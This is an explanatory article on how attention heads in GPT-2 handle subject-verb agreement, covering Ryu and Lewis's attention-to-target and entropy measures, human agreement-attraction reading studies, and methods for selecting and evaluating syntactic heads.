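# Attention Entropy and Attention to Target: Measuring How a Transformer Head Handles Subject-Verb Dependencies

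## What a head does at the verb, and why other nouns matter

Attention to target and attention entropy are two measurements of an attention head, a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Whenever the model processes a word, each head divides a fixed amount of weight among the words available to it and gathers information from them in proportion. Attention to target is the share of weight that goes to the word a linguist would say the head should find. Attention entropy is a single number for how concentrated or scattered the weight is across all the words. Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, used both measures to study how GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, connects a verb with its subject when another noun could be mistaken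 for the subject. Psycholinguists had studied the same question in human readers for decades, and the measures are based on their reasoning.

### How one head sets its weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words mostly stay whole, so we can call tokens "words" here. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Some of this revision happens at each position separately, while attention heads move information from one position to another. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads operate at every word.

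Suppose the model has just read "were" in "The slogan on the posters were". A head multiplies the current vector at "were" by a matrix of numbers that it acquired in training, and the result is the *query*. A second matrix turns the vector at each visible position into a *key*, and a third turns it into a *value*. The head scores each position by the dot product of the query with that position's key: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of the length of the lists, *d*, since longer lists would otherwise give larger scores merely by being longer. Finally the softmax function converts the scores into shares:

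$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here *i* is the position of the verb, *j* is any position up to and including it, and *a*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight from the verb to the word at *j*. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The layer multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector at "were".

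Because the weights must sum to 1, one word can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose "slogan" scores 3, "posters" 2, and the other four words 0. The softmax then gives "slogan" a weight of 0.64, "posters" 0.23 and each of the rest 0.03. If a different distractor scored 0 in place of "posters", the weight on "slogan" would rise to 0.80. A second noun that resembles what the query picks out therefore draws weight from the subject, even when the subject's own score stays the same.

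The sum in the formula stops at position *i* because GPT-2 has access only to the current word and the ones before it. Models of the BERT family see both sides, so a head in BERT can also place weight on words after the verb. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, leave BERT out of their comparison with human readers because the people in their reference experiments had not yet seen the rest of the sentence.

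GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, without labels marking which noun is the subject. If a head comes to link verbs with subjects, it does so because that helps the prediction. Keys can carry more than a word's identity, because heads in earlier layers have already mixed information from preceding words into the vectors that reach a middle layer. The vector at "posters", for example, can record that a preposition came before it.

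### One sentence in four versions

An English verb agrees with its subject in number. "The slogan on the posters were designed to get attention" breaks this rule because the subject, "slogan", is singular and the verb, "were", is plural. People make this mistake and often fail to notice it. Linguists call this agreement attraction. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) gives an example based on words of Ronald Reagan from 1982, "The sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand." When experimenters ask speakers to complete a phrase like "The key to the cabinets", about 13% of the completions have a plural verb. The error rate for "The keys to the cabinet" is only about 3%, so a plural distractor causes far more errors than a singular one.

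The slogan sentence comes from a set that Wagers and colleagues wrote for reading experiments and that Ryu and Lewis later ran through GPT-2. Each item has four versions, which vary whether the verb agrees with the subject and whether the distractor has the same number as the verb.

| Sentence | Verb agrees with subject? | Distractor matches verb? |
|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster was designed … | yes | yes (interfering) |
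| The slogan on the posters was designed … | yes | no (non-interfering) |
| The slogan on the posters were designed … | no | yes (interfering) |
| The slogan on the poster were designed … | no | no (non-interfering) |

The labels may confuse readers who know the older literature. Here, a distractor is "interfering" if it matches the *verb* in number, so the interfering noun is the plural "posters" in the ungrammatical pair and the singular "poster" in the grammatical pair. Work on agreement attraction usually singles out the noun that differs in number from the *subject*, which is "posters" in both pairs. The two conventions therefore single out opposite versions of the grammatical sentences, and a slow-down from attraction under one is a speed-up from interference under the other.

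### Why a matching noun should interfere

The theory behind the "interfering" label is cue-based retrieval. On this view, people can keep very little of a sentence in the focus of attention, so when they reach a verb they have to retrieve its subject from memory. The verb supplies a few features as cues, such as "subject" and "plural" for "were", and the reader's memory compares all stored items with these cues at once. Wagers and colleagues liken the cues to keywords in an internet search, where a result may match all or only some of them.

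Similarity-based interference arises when more than one item matches. *Interference patterns in subject-verb agreement and reflexives revisited* (Jäger, Mertzen and colleagues, 2020) explains its two forms with the retrieval model that Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth published in 2005.

In the grammatical sentences, the cues at "was" are "subject" and "singular", and "slogan" matches both. If the other noun is "poster", it also matches "singular". In the model, sharing a cue lowers the activation of both nouns, and a less active item takes longer to retrieve. This is called cue overload, and the theory predicts that it causes a slow-down at the verb.

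In the ungrammatical sentences, no noun matches both cues of "were". "Slogan" matches only "subject", and "posters" matches only "plural", so the reader retrieves whichever is more active at that moment. Retrieval is then a race between two processes, and when their average times are similar, the average winning time is shorter than either process's own average. Jäger and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that average 500 and 520 ms, each with a standard deviation of 50 ms. If the two are independent, the winner averages about 481 ms. If the second process averages 620 ms instead, the winner averages 499 ms, and almost all of the benefit disappears. This leads to the odd prediction that a misleading noun speeds up reading, even though the reader sometimes retrieves the wrong subject.

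In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference in Human Sentence Processing*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) prefer a more ordinary explanation for the same speed-up. On their account, a reader who correctly retrieves "slogan" notices the error and takes time to reanalyze the sentence, whereas a reader who retrieves "posters" misses the error and reads on.

Retrieval can also become harder because memories fade. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) distinguishes between distance-based accounts, in which difficulty grows with the gap between the two words, and content-based accounts, in which it grows with shared features. The four versions above keep "slogan" and the verb the same number of words apart, so any difference between them must come from content.

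### What human readers do

Wagers and colleagues found this speed-up using self-paced reading, in which people press a key to uncover each word while a computer times them. In one experiment they analysed the times of 56 readers on sentences of the slogan type. After an ungrammatical verb, readers took 416 ms on the next word when the distractor was singular and 358 ms when it was plural. In grammatical sentences the times were 314 and 321 ms, a difference well within chance. Judgments by a group of 16 people followed the same pattern. They accepted 25% of the ungrammatical sentences when the distractor was singular and 55% when it was plural, but accepted more than 90% of the grammatical ones in either case.

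Attraction also occurred when the distractor was not next to the verb, as in "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning", where the plural noun comes before the subject and "runner" is beside the verb. But a singular distractor made no difference when the subject was plural.

Across studies, the speed-up is smaller than 58 ms. A 2017 meta-analysis estimated it at 22 ms, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 36 ms (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model). Jäger and colleagues later tracked the eyes of 181 readers and found an interval for subject-verb agreement from a speed-up of 46 ms to a slow-down of 3 ms. The interval excluded zero only when they pooled these sentences with similar ones containing reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", which gave a speed-up of 5 to 41 ms. This is still decent support for an effect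 that so many studies agree on, but the effect is probably not large.

The evidence for a slow-down in grammatical sentences is weaker. The 2017 meta-analysis estimated a 7 ms speed-up instead, with an interval that included zero. Nicenboim, Vasishth and colleagues (2018) report the best evidence for a slow-down in *Exploratory and confirmatory analyses in sentence processing*. They put two distractors into each German sentence to make an effect easier to detect. They tested 82 readers, looked for where an effect appeared, and then tested 100 more. The pooled estimate was a slow-down of 9 ms, with an interval from 0 to 18 ms, and they warn that it is probably too high because they had used the first group's data to choose which word to analyse. (Ryu and Lewis cite this as an eye-tracking study with 185 participants, but it was a self-paced reading study with 182.) The eye-tracking data of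 Jäger and colleagues are compatible with anything from an 18 ms speed-up to a 28 ms slow-down.

Much larger samples point the other way. *Agreement Attraction (but No Interference) in Grammatical Sentences*, a conference poster by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg, reports three online experiments with between 3,600 and 4,296 readers each. In grammatical sentences, people read more slowly when the distractor was plural and so did *not* match the verb, although in one experiment this happened only when the distractor also fitted the verb in meaning. Cue-based retrieval predicts the reverse, but a rival family of theories predicts this result. In those theories, the plural distractor distorts the reader's memory of the subject's number before the verb arrives, so a correct "was" looks like a mistake. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026)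 adds that such theories also better explain certain effects of meaning, for instance when a singular noun refers to a collection.

Retrieval theory still has support from sentences in which the competing noun shares animacy or grammatical role with the subject, as Nicenboim and colleagues point out. Readers take longer over "was complaining" when "the resident" was living near a dangerous *neighbor* than near a dangerous *warehouse*. The meta-analytic slow-down for features of this kind is 13 ms, with an interval from 2 to 28 ms. Number in particular seems to be a weak source of slow-downs. One possible reason, suggested by Wagers and colleagues, is that readers predict the verb's number from the subject and search memory only when the verb violates the prediction. A grammatical sentence would then trigger no search by number.

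The firmest human evidence to compare a language model with is that a plural distractor speeds up reading in ungrammatical sentences with a singular subject. The human effect in grammatical sentences is not settled, so a model that shows interference there could match people, fail to match them, or match their memory processes but not their reading times.

### From retrieval cues to queries

Reading times need a counterpart on the model's side, and the usual one is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

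$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal calculated with a base-2 logarithm is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. According to surprisal theory, reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested eleven left-to-right models on slogan-type sentences. The verb's surprisal averaged 5.5 bits when it was grammatical, a probability of about 1 in 45, and 11.3 bits when it was ungrammatical, or about 1 in 2,500.

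Surprisal describes the output of the whole model, but not how the model produced it. GPT-2 computes the probability of "were" when its last input is "posters", but a head can distribute attention from "were" only after the model has received "were" as input. The attention weights at the verb therefore cannot have caused the verb's surprisal, though both may reflect the same underlying vectors for the two nouns.

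Ryu and Lewis turned to attention heads because attention resembles memory retrieval, a resemblance that Timkey and Linzen later spelled out in detail. The query corresponds to the retrieval cues, since both come from the current word and select earlier material. Each key corresponds to the features of one item in memory. The attention score corresponds to the item's activation, because both depend on how well the features match. A head also compares its query with all the keys at once, just as retrieval searches memory in parallel. In older models of memory, researchers pick features such as "subject" and "plural" by hand. The transformer has an advantage over these models because its heads learn whatever features help to predict the next word.

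Attention only partly resembles retrieval in the classical theory, which ends with one item, whereas a head returns a blend. People retrieve perhaps one or two items per word, while GPT-2 performs 144 retrievals per word if every head counts as one. Timkey and Linzen built a model with a single head for this reason. A head also takes the same time whether its weights are scattered or concentrated, so relating those weights to reading time requires a further assumption.

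Still, if a head that links verbs to subjects works like cue-based retrieval, a distractor noun that matches the verb in number should reduce the attention on the subject and make the attention distribution more spread out. Ryu and Lewis found both changes in one head of GPT-2.

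## How a head is identified as the subject-verb head

GPT-2's heads are not labeled by function, so Ryu and Lewis had to search all 144 for one that links verbs with their subjects. They searched with ordinary text and kept the slogan sentences for the experiment. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run a parser, a program that marks grammatical relations, over a large body of text and collect the pairs of verb and subject.
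2. Note how far back the subject stands in each pair and find the most frequent distance. The share of pairs at that distance is the positional baseline.
3. Run the same sentences through the model. For each head, count how often the largest attention weight from the verb falls on the subject. This share is the head's accuracy.
4. Keep the heads whose accuracy clearly exceeds the baseline.

The baseline matters because English subjects often come right before their verbs, so a head that attends to the previous word, whatever it is, will often attend to the subject by coincidence. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average.

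### Where the procedure comes from

Ryu and Lewis took the procedure from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), a study of which heads in a translation model are useful. The model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 heads. Voita and colleagues ran the CoreNLP parser over many sentences that the model had not seen in training, and called a head "syntactic" if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than the positional baseline.

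For attention from verb to subject, the best head Voita and colleagues found reached 45% against a baseline of 35% in a model trained on WMT data, a standard collection of translated text. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head reached 77% against a baseline of 45%. Voita and colleagues suspect that grammatical person explains the gap. More than half of the subjects in the subtitles are first or second person, compared with 9% in the WMT data, so a model translating the subtitles into Russian has more verb endings to get right. Sentence length may also contribute, since sentences average 8 tokens in the subtitles and 24 in the WMT data, and a short sentence has fewer wrong words to attend to.

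Clark and colleagues published a similar test a few weeks later. They scored each of BERT's 144 heads on the Penn Treebank, which includes newspaper text already annotated for grammar, and compared the scores with those of a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. The best head for subjects scored 58.5%, against 45.5% for the rule. Subjects were one of the harder relations. The best head for direct objects scored 86.8% against 40.0%, and the best for determiners such as "the" scored 94.3% against 51.7%.

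The best-scoring subject head in BERT attends from the subject to the verb. A GPT-2 head cannot do this in a normal English sentence, because the verb comes after the subject and GPT-2 cannot attend to later words. Ryu and Lewis needed a head that attends from the verb back to the subject, so the BERT result is a precedent for their method but not for this kind of head.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on a larger BERT with 384 heads and ignored the direction of attention. They added a second baseline, the same network with random weights. The best head in the trained network found 60.7% of subject relations, while the positional rule found 40.4% and the best head in the random network found 16.8%.

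### The selection in GPT-2

Ryu and Lewis ran CoreNLP on 148,376 sentences from the Brown and Gutenberg corpora and extracted 49,145 subject relations, about one for every three sentences, which is surprisingly few for English prose. The subject stood immediately before its verb in 42% of the pairs. Four heads exceeded this baseline: head4_3 (layer 4, head 3) with 59%, head3_6 with 51%, and head6_0 and head2_9 with 49% each. Ryu and Lewis expected the four heads to play different roles but used only head4_3 in the analysis.

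| Study | Model | Attention counted | Best head | Positional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, WMT data | translation, 48 heads | verb to subject | 45% | 35% |
| Voita and colleagues, subtitles | translation, 48 heads | verb to subject | 77% | 45% |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT, 144 heads | subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Htut and colleagues | BERT, 384 heads | either direction | 60.7% | 40.4% |
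| Ryu and Lewis | GPT-2, 144 heads | verb to subject | 59% | 42% |

In the rule "at least 10% more often than the baseline", 10% means a tenth of the baseline rather than ten percentage points. This is clear from Ryu and Lewis's second search, in which they looked for heads that link reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" with the nouns they refer to. The baseline there was 22%, and they set the threshold at 24.2%, which is 22 × 1.1.

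This threshold is quite low. For subjects it is 46.2%, and all four heads meet it. If the required margin were ten percentage points, the threshold would be 52% and only head4_3 would pass. Two of the four reflexive heads, with 27% and 25%, would also fail. Head4_3 qualifies under either reading, but the claim that GPT-2 has four subject-verb heads depends on the lenient one.

Even head4_3 gives its largest weight to a word other than the subject at about four verbs in ten. These cases count as misses even when the subject receives almost as much attention, such as 0.30 against 0.31 for another word. A subject that receives only 0.20 still counts as a hit if every other word receives less. One head can therefore have higher accuracy than another but lower average attention to target.

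The word pairs in the search also differ from those in the experiment. Parsers of this kind attach both the subject and the auxiliary to the main verb, as Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) point out for "is chasing" in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*. So in "The slogan on the posters were designed", the parser links "slogan" with "designed", but the experiment measures attention from "were". A head could do well on one link and poorly on the other, and the 59% figure does not distinguish between the two.

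### Other ways to choose

*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* uses a looser criterion and chooses a whole layer instead of a head. It chooses the layer in which the subject is most often among the verb's five most attended tokens. For English, this is layer 6 of BERT, with 63.1%. If a sentence has ten words besides the verb, five random picks will include the subject half of the time, so 63.1% is not necessarily a better result than 59%.

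Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, start from the subject rather than the verb. For each word, they take the strongest attention link in either direction and check whether it connects the word to its grammatical parent, which for a subject is the verb. "Slogan" counts as a hit only if the link from "were" back to it is stronger than the link to it from any other later word and stronger than the link from "slogan" to the word before it.

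Ryu and Lewis fix the verb and compare the words before it. A head that attends to "slogan" from every later word in the sentence would pass their test perfectly, even though it treats the verb like any other later word. The same head could easily fail Aoyama and Wilcox's test.

However, the second test has a problem of scale. The tenth word in a text divides its attention among ten words, so each gets 0.1 on average. In a window of 1,024 tokens, the average weight the tenth word receives from later words is only about 0.002. Aoyama and Wilcox rescaled the weights and got similar results.

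A third method chooses heads by their effect on the model's output. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) altered the output of each head in turn and measured how far the model's preference between verbs such as "is" and "are" shifted. They measured this at the last word before the verb, so the heads they select carry the subject's number towards a verb that has not yet appeared, whereas head4_3 attends from the verb itself. The same head might do both, but neither method shows that it does.

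Researchers do not always choose the same head, even within one model. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, used the tenth head of the third layer as their subject head in the smallest GPT-2. With layers and heads numbered from zero, this appears to be head2_9, which tied for last place in Ryu and Lewis's list. On Lee, Nair and Feldman's sentences, it gave the subject an average attention weight of 0.52. A head that barely qualifies as a subject head on general text can therefore still give the subject about half of its attention on a particular set of sentences.

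### Syntactic heads during training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers usually use the Pythia models to study when subject-verb heads appear and whether they last, because Pythia's checkpoints start very early.

Aoyama and Wilcox found that heads that track grammatical relations appear suddenly during training. They averaged the accuracy of the best head for each relation, weighted by how common the relation is. In small GPT-2 models they trained themselves, this score jumped between 16 and 64 million tokens of training, and in Pythia it jumped at around 512 million. Soon afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one is grammatical and the other is not.

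Aoyama and Wilcox then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. The attachment score stayed low, and BLiMP scores fell further as the penalty increased. This is decent evidence that such attention helps a model learn grammar, although the penalty acts on every head at once and may disrupt other functions. But a higher score need not mean better grammar. They cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who compared 25 BERT models with different random starting weights and found no significant correlation between the attention score and BLiMP accuracy.

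*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks attention to target, measured from the critical word to the earlier word that determines its form. The largest changes occurred in a few heads, which differed between grammatical phenomena. Attention to target increased most in an early layer for determiner-noun agreement and in later layers for subject-verb agreement.

Yao and colleagues show that the leading heads can also change after the model has learned agreement. They studied one training run of pythia-1b and ten of the smaller pythia-410m. By step 2,000 of 143,000, pythia-1b chose the right verb form in 99.0% of test pairs, and two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of the number information. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, when accuracy was 94.8%. None of the eleven runs had the same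 three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the final step. A head identified as the subject-verb head at one checkpoint of one model may therefore not have that role at another checkpoint or in another model, even if the behaviour is stable.

Random starting weights also matter. Yang and colleagues adapted Aoyama and Wilcox's probe to find heads that attend to function words, such as "the" and "of". They trained GPT-2 on natural English and on altered versions of it, and measured how evenly the leading role was spread over heads across BLiMP categories. On average, natural English gave the most concentrated pattern, with an entropy of 2.74 bits. But its three runs had entropies of 2.05, 2.47 and 3.71 bits, which vary too much for an average of so few runs to be reliable. In the 3.71-bit run, three of the altered languages gave a more concentrated pattern than natural English.

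### Does a high score mean specialisation?

Ryu and Lewis call their four heads "partly specialized" for subjects. "Partly" is appropriate because the selection procedure examines only attention from the verb, whereas a specialized head should also do something different at other words.

The leading heads seem to do more than link subjects with verbs. Head4_3 and head6_0 are also on Ryu and Lewis's list of heads for reflexive pronouns. Both uses could still reflect one general function, since the noun that "themselves" refers to is usually a subject. Clark and colleagues report that BERT's best subject head is also its best at linking a word like "because" with the verb of its clause. "Attends to the verb of the clause" would describe that head better than "attends from subject to verb".

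A more serious difficulty is that easy cases dominate the corpus. Suppose that head4_3 found every one of the 42% of subjects that stand right before their verbs. To reach 59% overall, it would need to find only 29% of the others:

$$0.42 \times 1 + 0.58 \times b = 0.59 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx 0.29$$

For a head at 49%, *b* would be 0.12. The true split may be much more favourable, but the published figure does not rule this one out. In the slogan sentences the subject stands four words before "were", so these harder cases are the relevant ones. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, give a reason to expect worse results there. When they tried to recover grammatical relations from the internal vectors of five models, including GPT-2, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. They tested vectors rather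 than single heads, so the parallel is only suggestive.

A head can also beat the positional baseline with a slightly better shortcut, such as attending from each verb to the nearest preceding noun or pronoun. This shortcut finds the subject in "The dog quickly ran", where the previous-word rule fails, but it picks "posters" in the slogan sentence. GPT-2 heads that put most of their weight on the first token of the input, regardless of its meaning, also score a hit when a sentence begins with its subject, as in "She left".

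Clark and colleagues show how to deal with this in the part of their paper on words that refer to the same thing. They compared the best head (65%) with picking the nearest candidate (27%), picking the nearest candidate with the same main word (52%) and a set of hand-written rules (69%). The subject tests have only the fixed-distance rule for comparison.

Parser error looks like a smaller problem. Clark et al. and Htut et al. used annotated corpora instead of fresh parser output, and their best heads beat the baselines by 13 and 20 percentage points, compared with 17 for Ryu and Lewis. The studies differ in model and direction of attention, but nothing suggests that CoreNLP's mistakes produced the result. They could still bias it, because if the parser wrongly marks "posters" as the subject, a head that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

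Luck in picking the best of 144 heads cannot explain a lead of 17 points, because with 49,145 pairs the standard error of a 59% accuracy is only about 0.2 percentage points. The reflexive search had only 510 sentences, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. Its threshold is 2.2 points above the baseline, so a head whose true accuracy equals the baseline would pass about one time in nine. The reflexive heads at 25% and 27% may well have passed by chance, but the best one, at 44%, did not. Timkey and Linzen avoid this selection problem because their model has a single head, which also learned to attend to the subject without labels.

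The last weakness is that a single head may represent only part of the subject-verb relation. Voita and colleagues found several heads for the same relation, and when they removed most of a model's heads, some functions moved to the remaining ones. In BERT, the best single head identified the grammatical parent of 34.5% of words, whereas a classifier that combined all the heads with information about the words reached 77%. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes one type of head that attends strongly from verb to subject and another that spreads its attention over all earlier words, though it presents these roles as tentative. If several heads represent the relation, a distractor could draw head4_3's attention away from the subject while another head still links the verb to it.

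### What a stricter selection would fix

Held-out selection means choosing the head on one set of sentences and reporting its accuracy on another. This removes the boost that luck gives the top-scoring head, which is negligible for Ryu and Lewis's subject heads but not for the weaker reflexive ones. It is more useful when the second set comes from a different kind of text, since a head may score highest on old novels but not on news. Aoyama and Wilcox chose and scored their best heads on the same pairs, while Yao and colleagues chose theirs on 400 sentence pairs and evaluated them on 192 others.

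A test set containing only sentences with another noun between subject and verb, such as those beginning "The key to the cabinets", would address the larger problem. A head that attends to the previous word or the nearest noun would score close to zero, and a high score would be hard to get without some sensitivity to grammatical structure. The sentences should vary in length and in their opening words, so that a head can't score well by attending to the first token or a fixed distance back. Measuring attention from the verb that shows agreement, "were" instead of "designed", would also make the head selection consistent with the experiment.

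Neither change would show that the model *uses* the head's attention to choose a verb form. Showing that requires an intervention like that of Yao and colleagues. For head4_3, the slogan sentences with a non-matching distractor already provide a partial check on distance. If the head can find a subject four words back, its attention to target should be high in those sentences.

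## Attention to target and other measures of where attention goes

Attention to target is one of the weights that a head produces at the verb. Ryu and Lewis write it as Attn(*w*<sub>cue</sub>, *w*<sub>target</sub>), where the cue word is the verb and the target word is its subject. Other researchers have used different measures of how a head treats the subject. In the formulas below, *v* is the verb, *s* the subject noun and *n* the distractor noun.

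| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to target | Attn(v,s) | How much of the head's attention reaches the subject? |
| Attention to the distractor | Attn(v,n) | How much reaches the distractor? |
| Relative attention | Attn(v,s) / (Attn(v,s) + Attn(v,n)) | Of the attention on the two nouns, what share goes to the subject? |
| Top-rank accuracy | share of sentences in which Attn(v,s) exceeds the weight on every other word | How often does the subject come first? |
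| Confusion score | −log₂ of the subject's share among the candidate noun phrases, after averaging over heads | How far is a whole layer from singling out the subject? |

Timkey and Linzen introduced relative attention to predict whether people would notice that a sentence is wrong. They argue that this depends on which of the two nouns a reader retrieves, so the measure excludes attention to the rest of the sentence. A value of 0.5 means that the head attends equally to the two nouns.

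### One sentence, two attention patterns

Suppose a head distributes its attention from "were" over the five words before it in one of two ways:

| Pattern | The | slogan | on | the | posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between the nouns | .10 | .40 | .05 | .05 | .40 |
| Spread over the other words | .15 | .40 | .15 | .15 | .15 |

Attention to target is .40 in both patterns, but relative attention is .40/.80 = .50 in the split pattern and .40/.55 = .73 in the spread pattern. In the split pattern "posters" receives as much weight as the subject, while in the spread pattern it receives no more than "on". A researcher who reported only attention to target would miss this difference.

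The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

$$\text{Attn}(v,s) = \big[\text{Attn}(v,s) + \text{Attn}(v,n)\big] \times \text{relative attention}$$

The term in brackets is the combined weight on the two nouns. The identity gives .80 × .50 for the split pattern and .55 × .73 for the spread pattern. Attention to target can therefore fall because the two nouns receive less weight in total or because the subject receives a smaller share of that weight.

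The example leaves out the weight that GPT-2 places on the verb itself. If "were" received .20 and the other weights shrank in proportion, attention to target in the split pattern would drop to .32, but relative attention would stay at .50. Timkey and Linzen's single-head model attends only to earlier words, so its attention to target is not directly comparable with GPT-2's, though relative attention avoids this particular mismatch.

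### Why other words drop out of the ratio

The softmax explains why relative attention is unaffected. Let *Z* be its denominator, the total over all visible words. Taking the logarithm of a weight gives a step that also appears in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026):

$$\ln \text{Attn}(v,s) = \text{score}(v,s) - \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{m} e^{\text{score}(v,m)}$$

The same equation holds for the distractor, with the same *Z*. Subtracting one from the other removes *Z*, and with it every other word in the sentence:

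$$\ln \frac{\text{Attn}(v,s)}{\text{Attn}(v,n)} = \text{score}(v,s) - \text{score}(v,n)$$

Relative attention is this difference converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{relative attention} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\text{score}(v,s) - \text{score}(v,n)]}}$$

With the scores used earlier to introduce the softmax (3 for "slogan", 2 for "posters" and 0 for the other four words), attention to target is .64 and relative attention is .73. If the score of the opening "The" rises from 0 to 3, attention to target falls to .40 and attention to the distractor falls from .23 to .15. Relative attention stays at .73 because the two nouns' scores still differ by 1.

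Attention to target falls whenever another word's score rises and the remaining scores stay the same. A small rise in the score of some word *m* lowers attention to target by about that rise times Attn(v,s) × Attn(v,m), so the same rise has a larger effect when *m* already has more weight. But another word's *weight* can rise without lowering attention to target. In the spread pattern, "on" has three times the weight it has in the split pattern, but the extra weight comes from "posters" and the subject's weight is unchanged.

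Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, make the same point using compositional data, the branch of statistics that deals with parts of a fixed whole. Dropping a word and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 leaves every ratio among the remaining words unchanged. In one of their examples, one head gives three words weights of .90, .08 and .02, and another gives them .70, .24 and .06. The middle word gets three times as much attention from the second head as from the first, yet both heads give it four times as much as the last word. Papamichalis and Ruane accept both kinds of measure but object to mixing up the questions they answer.

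They also don't claim that a transformer computes with ratios. A head's output depends on the full weights, so a subject with a weight of .03 contributes very little to it. If the distractor has a weight of .01, relative attention is a high .75 even though the head puts .96 of its weight on other tokens. This is a risk in GPT-2, whose heads put an average of .68 of their weight on the first token in Papamichalis and Ruane's data. Relative attention should therefore be reported with the combined weight on the two nouns.

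### "The subject gets less" and "the distractor competes"

Attention to target can support the claim that the subject gets less attention in one condition than in another, but it cannot show where the lost weight went. Ryu and Lewis expected the head to divide its attention between subject and distractor when the distractor matches the verb, but neither of the attention measures they report, attention to target and entropy, separately measures attention to the distractor. Their example of the weights in the four conditions is a useful illustration, but it is only one example.

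To support the claim that the distractor competes with the subject, relative attention must fall. Attention to the distractor should also be reported, but it is weak evidence on its own. It can rise just because the head attends less to "on" and "the", in which case attention to the subject may rise in the same proportion.

Even a fall in relative attention doesn't show whether the distractor's score rose or the subject's fell. In the slogan sentences, GPT-2 computes the vector at "slogan" from "The slogan" alone, so the subject's key is identical in all four versions. Any change in the score difference must come from the distractor's key or from the query at the verb. The query can change because "was" and "were" are different words, and because earlier layers have brought information from "poster" or "posters" to the verb. In sentences where the distractor comes before the subject, such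 as "The drivers who the runner wave to", the subject's key can also change.

Some studies measure attention to the subject without any competitor. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, gave models in 29 languages a prompt of the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". They picked the 20 heads with the largest effect on the predicted verb ending and measured how much of those heads' attention went to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The pronoun received about .29 of the attention in languages whose verbs change with the subject, compared with .18 in languages whose verbs do not.

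This supports a claim about how much attention the subject gets, and choosing heads by their effect makes the result more interesting than a raw average. But the prompt has no second candidate for subject, so the result has no bearing on interference. Differences in token count could also distort the comparison between languages. If a language uses more tokens for the same prompt, the softmax divides attention among more positions and would tend to give the pronoun a smaller share for reasons unrelated to grammar.

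### Counting how often the subject comes first

Top-rank accuracy, the measure that researchers use to select heads, reduces each sentence to a yes or a no. For *N* sentences, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Attn}(v_k,s_k) > \text{Attn}(v_k,j)\ \text{for every other word } j\big]$$

where **1** stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The result depends on which words count as rivals. Clark and colleagues left out the word's attention to itself and the special marker tokens that BERT adds to its input, although they report that ignoring the markers made little difference for most heads.

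How good an attention-to-target score looks also depends on what counts as chance. Timkey and Linzen compare their model with guessing any earlier word and with guessing any noun between the start of the dependency and the verb. In "The slogan on the posters were", these baselines are 20% and 50%. A head that reliably attends to nouns but doesn't distinguish subjects from distractors would score well above the first baseline but not the second, so the second is the relevant one for interference.

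A yes-or-no measure such as top-rank accuracy can change sharply because of a tiny difference in weights. If the subject's weight falls from .41 to .39 in each of 24 sentences while the distractor's rises from .39 to .41, attention to target drops by only .02 and relative attention from .51 to .49, but top-rank accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Accuracy can also stay at 100% through a large change, such as the subject's weight falling from .80 to .45 while the distractor's rises from .10 to .40. Accuracy is a reasonable way to search for a head, but the average log-ratio is much better for comparing sentence conditions.

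The looser top-five criterion of *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* avoids some of this, because a swap between first and second place no longer matters, though a swap between fifth and sixth still does. By that criterion, the best layers scored 48.2% in German, 53.0% in Turkish and 69.3% in Russian. The criterion is also useless for short sentences. In the slogan example, only five words come before the verb, so the subject always ranks in the top five among them.

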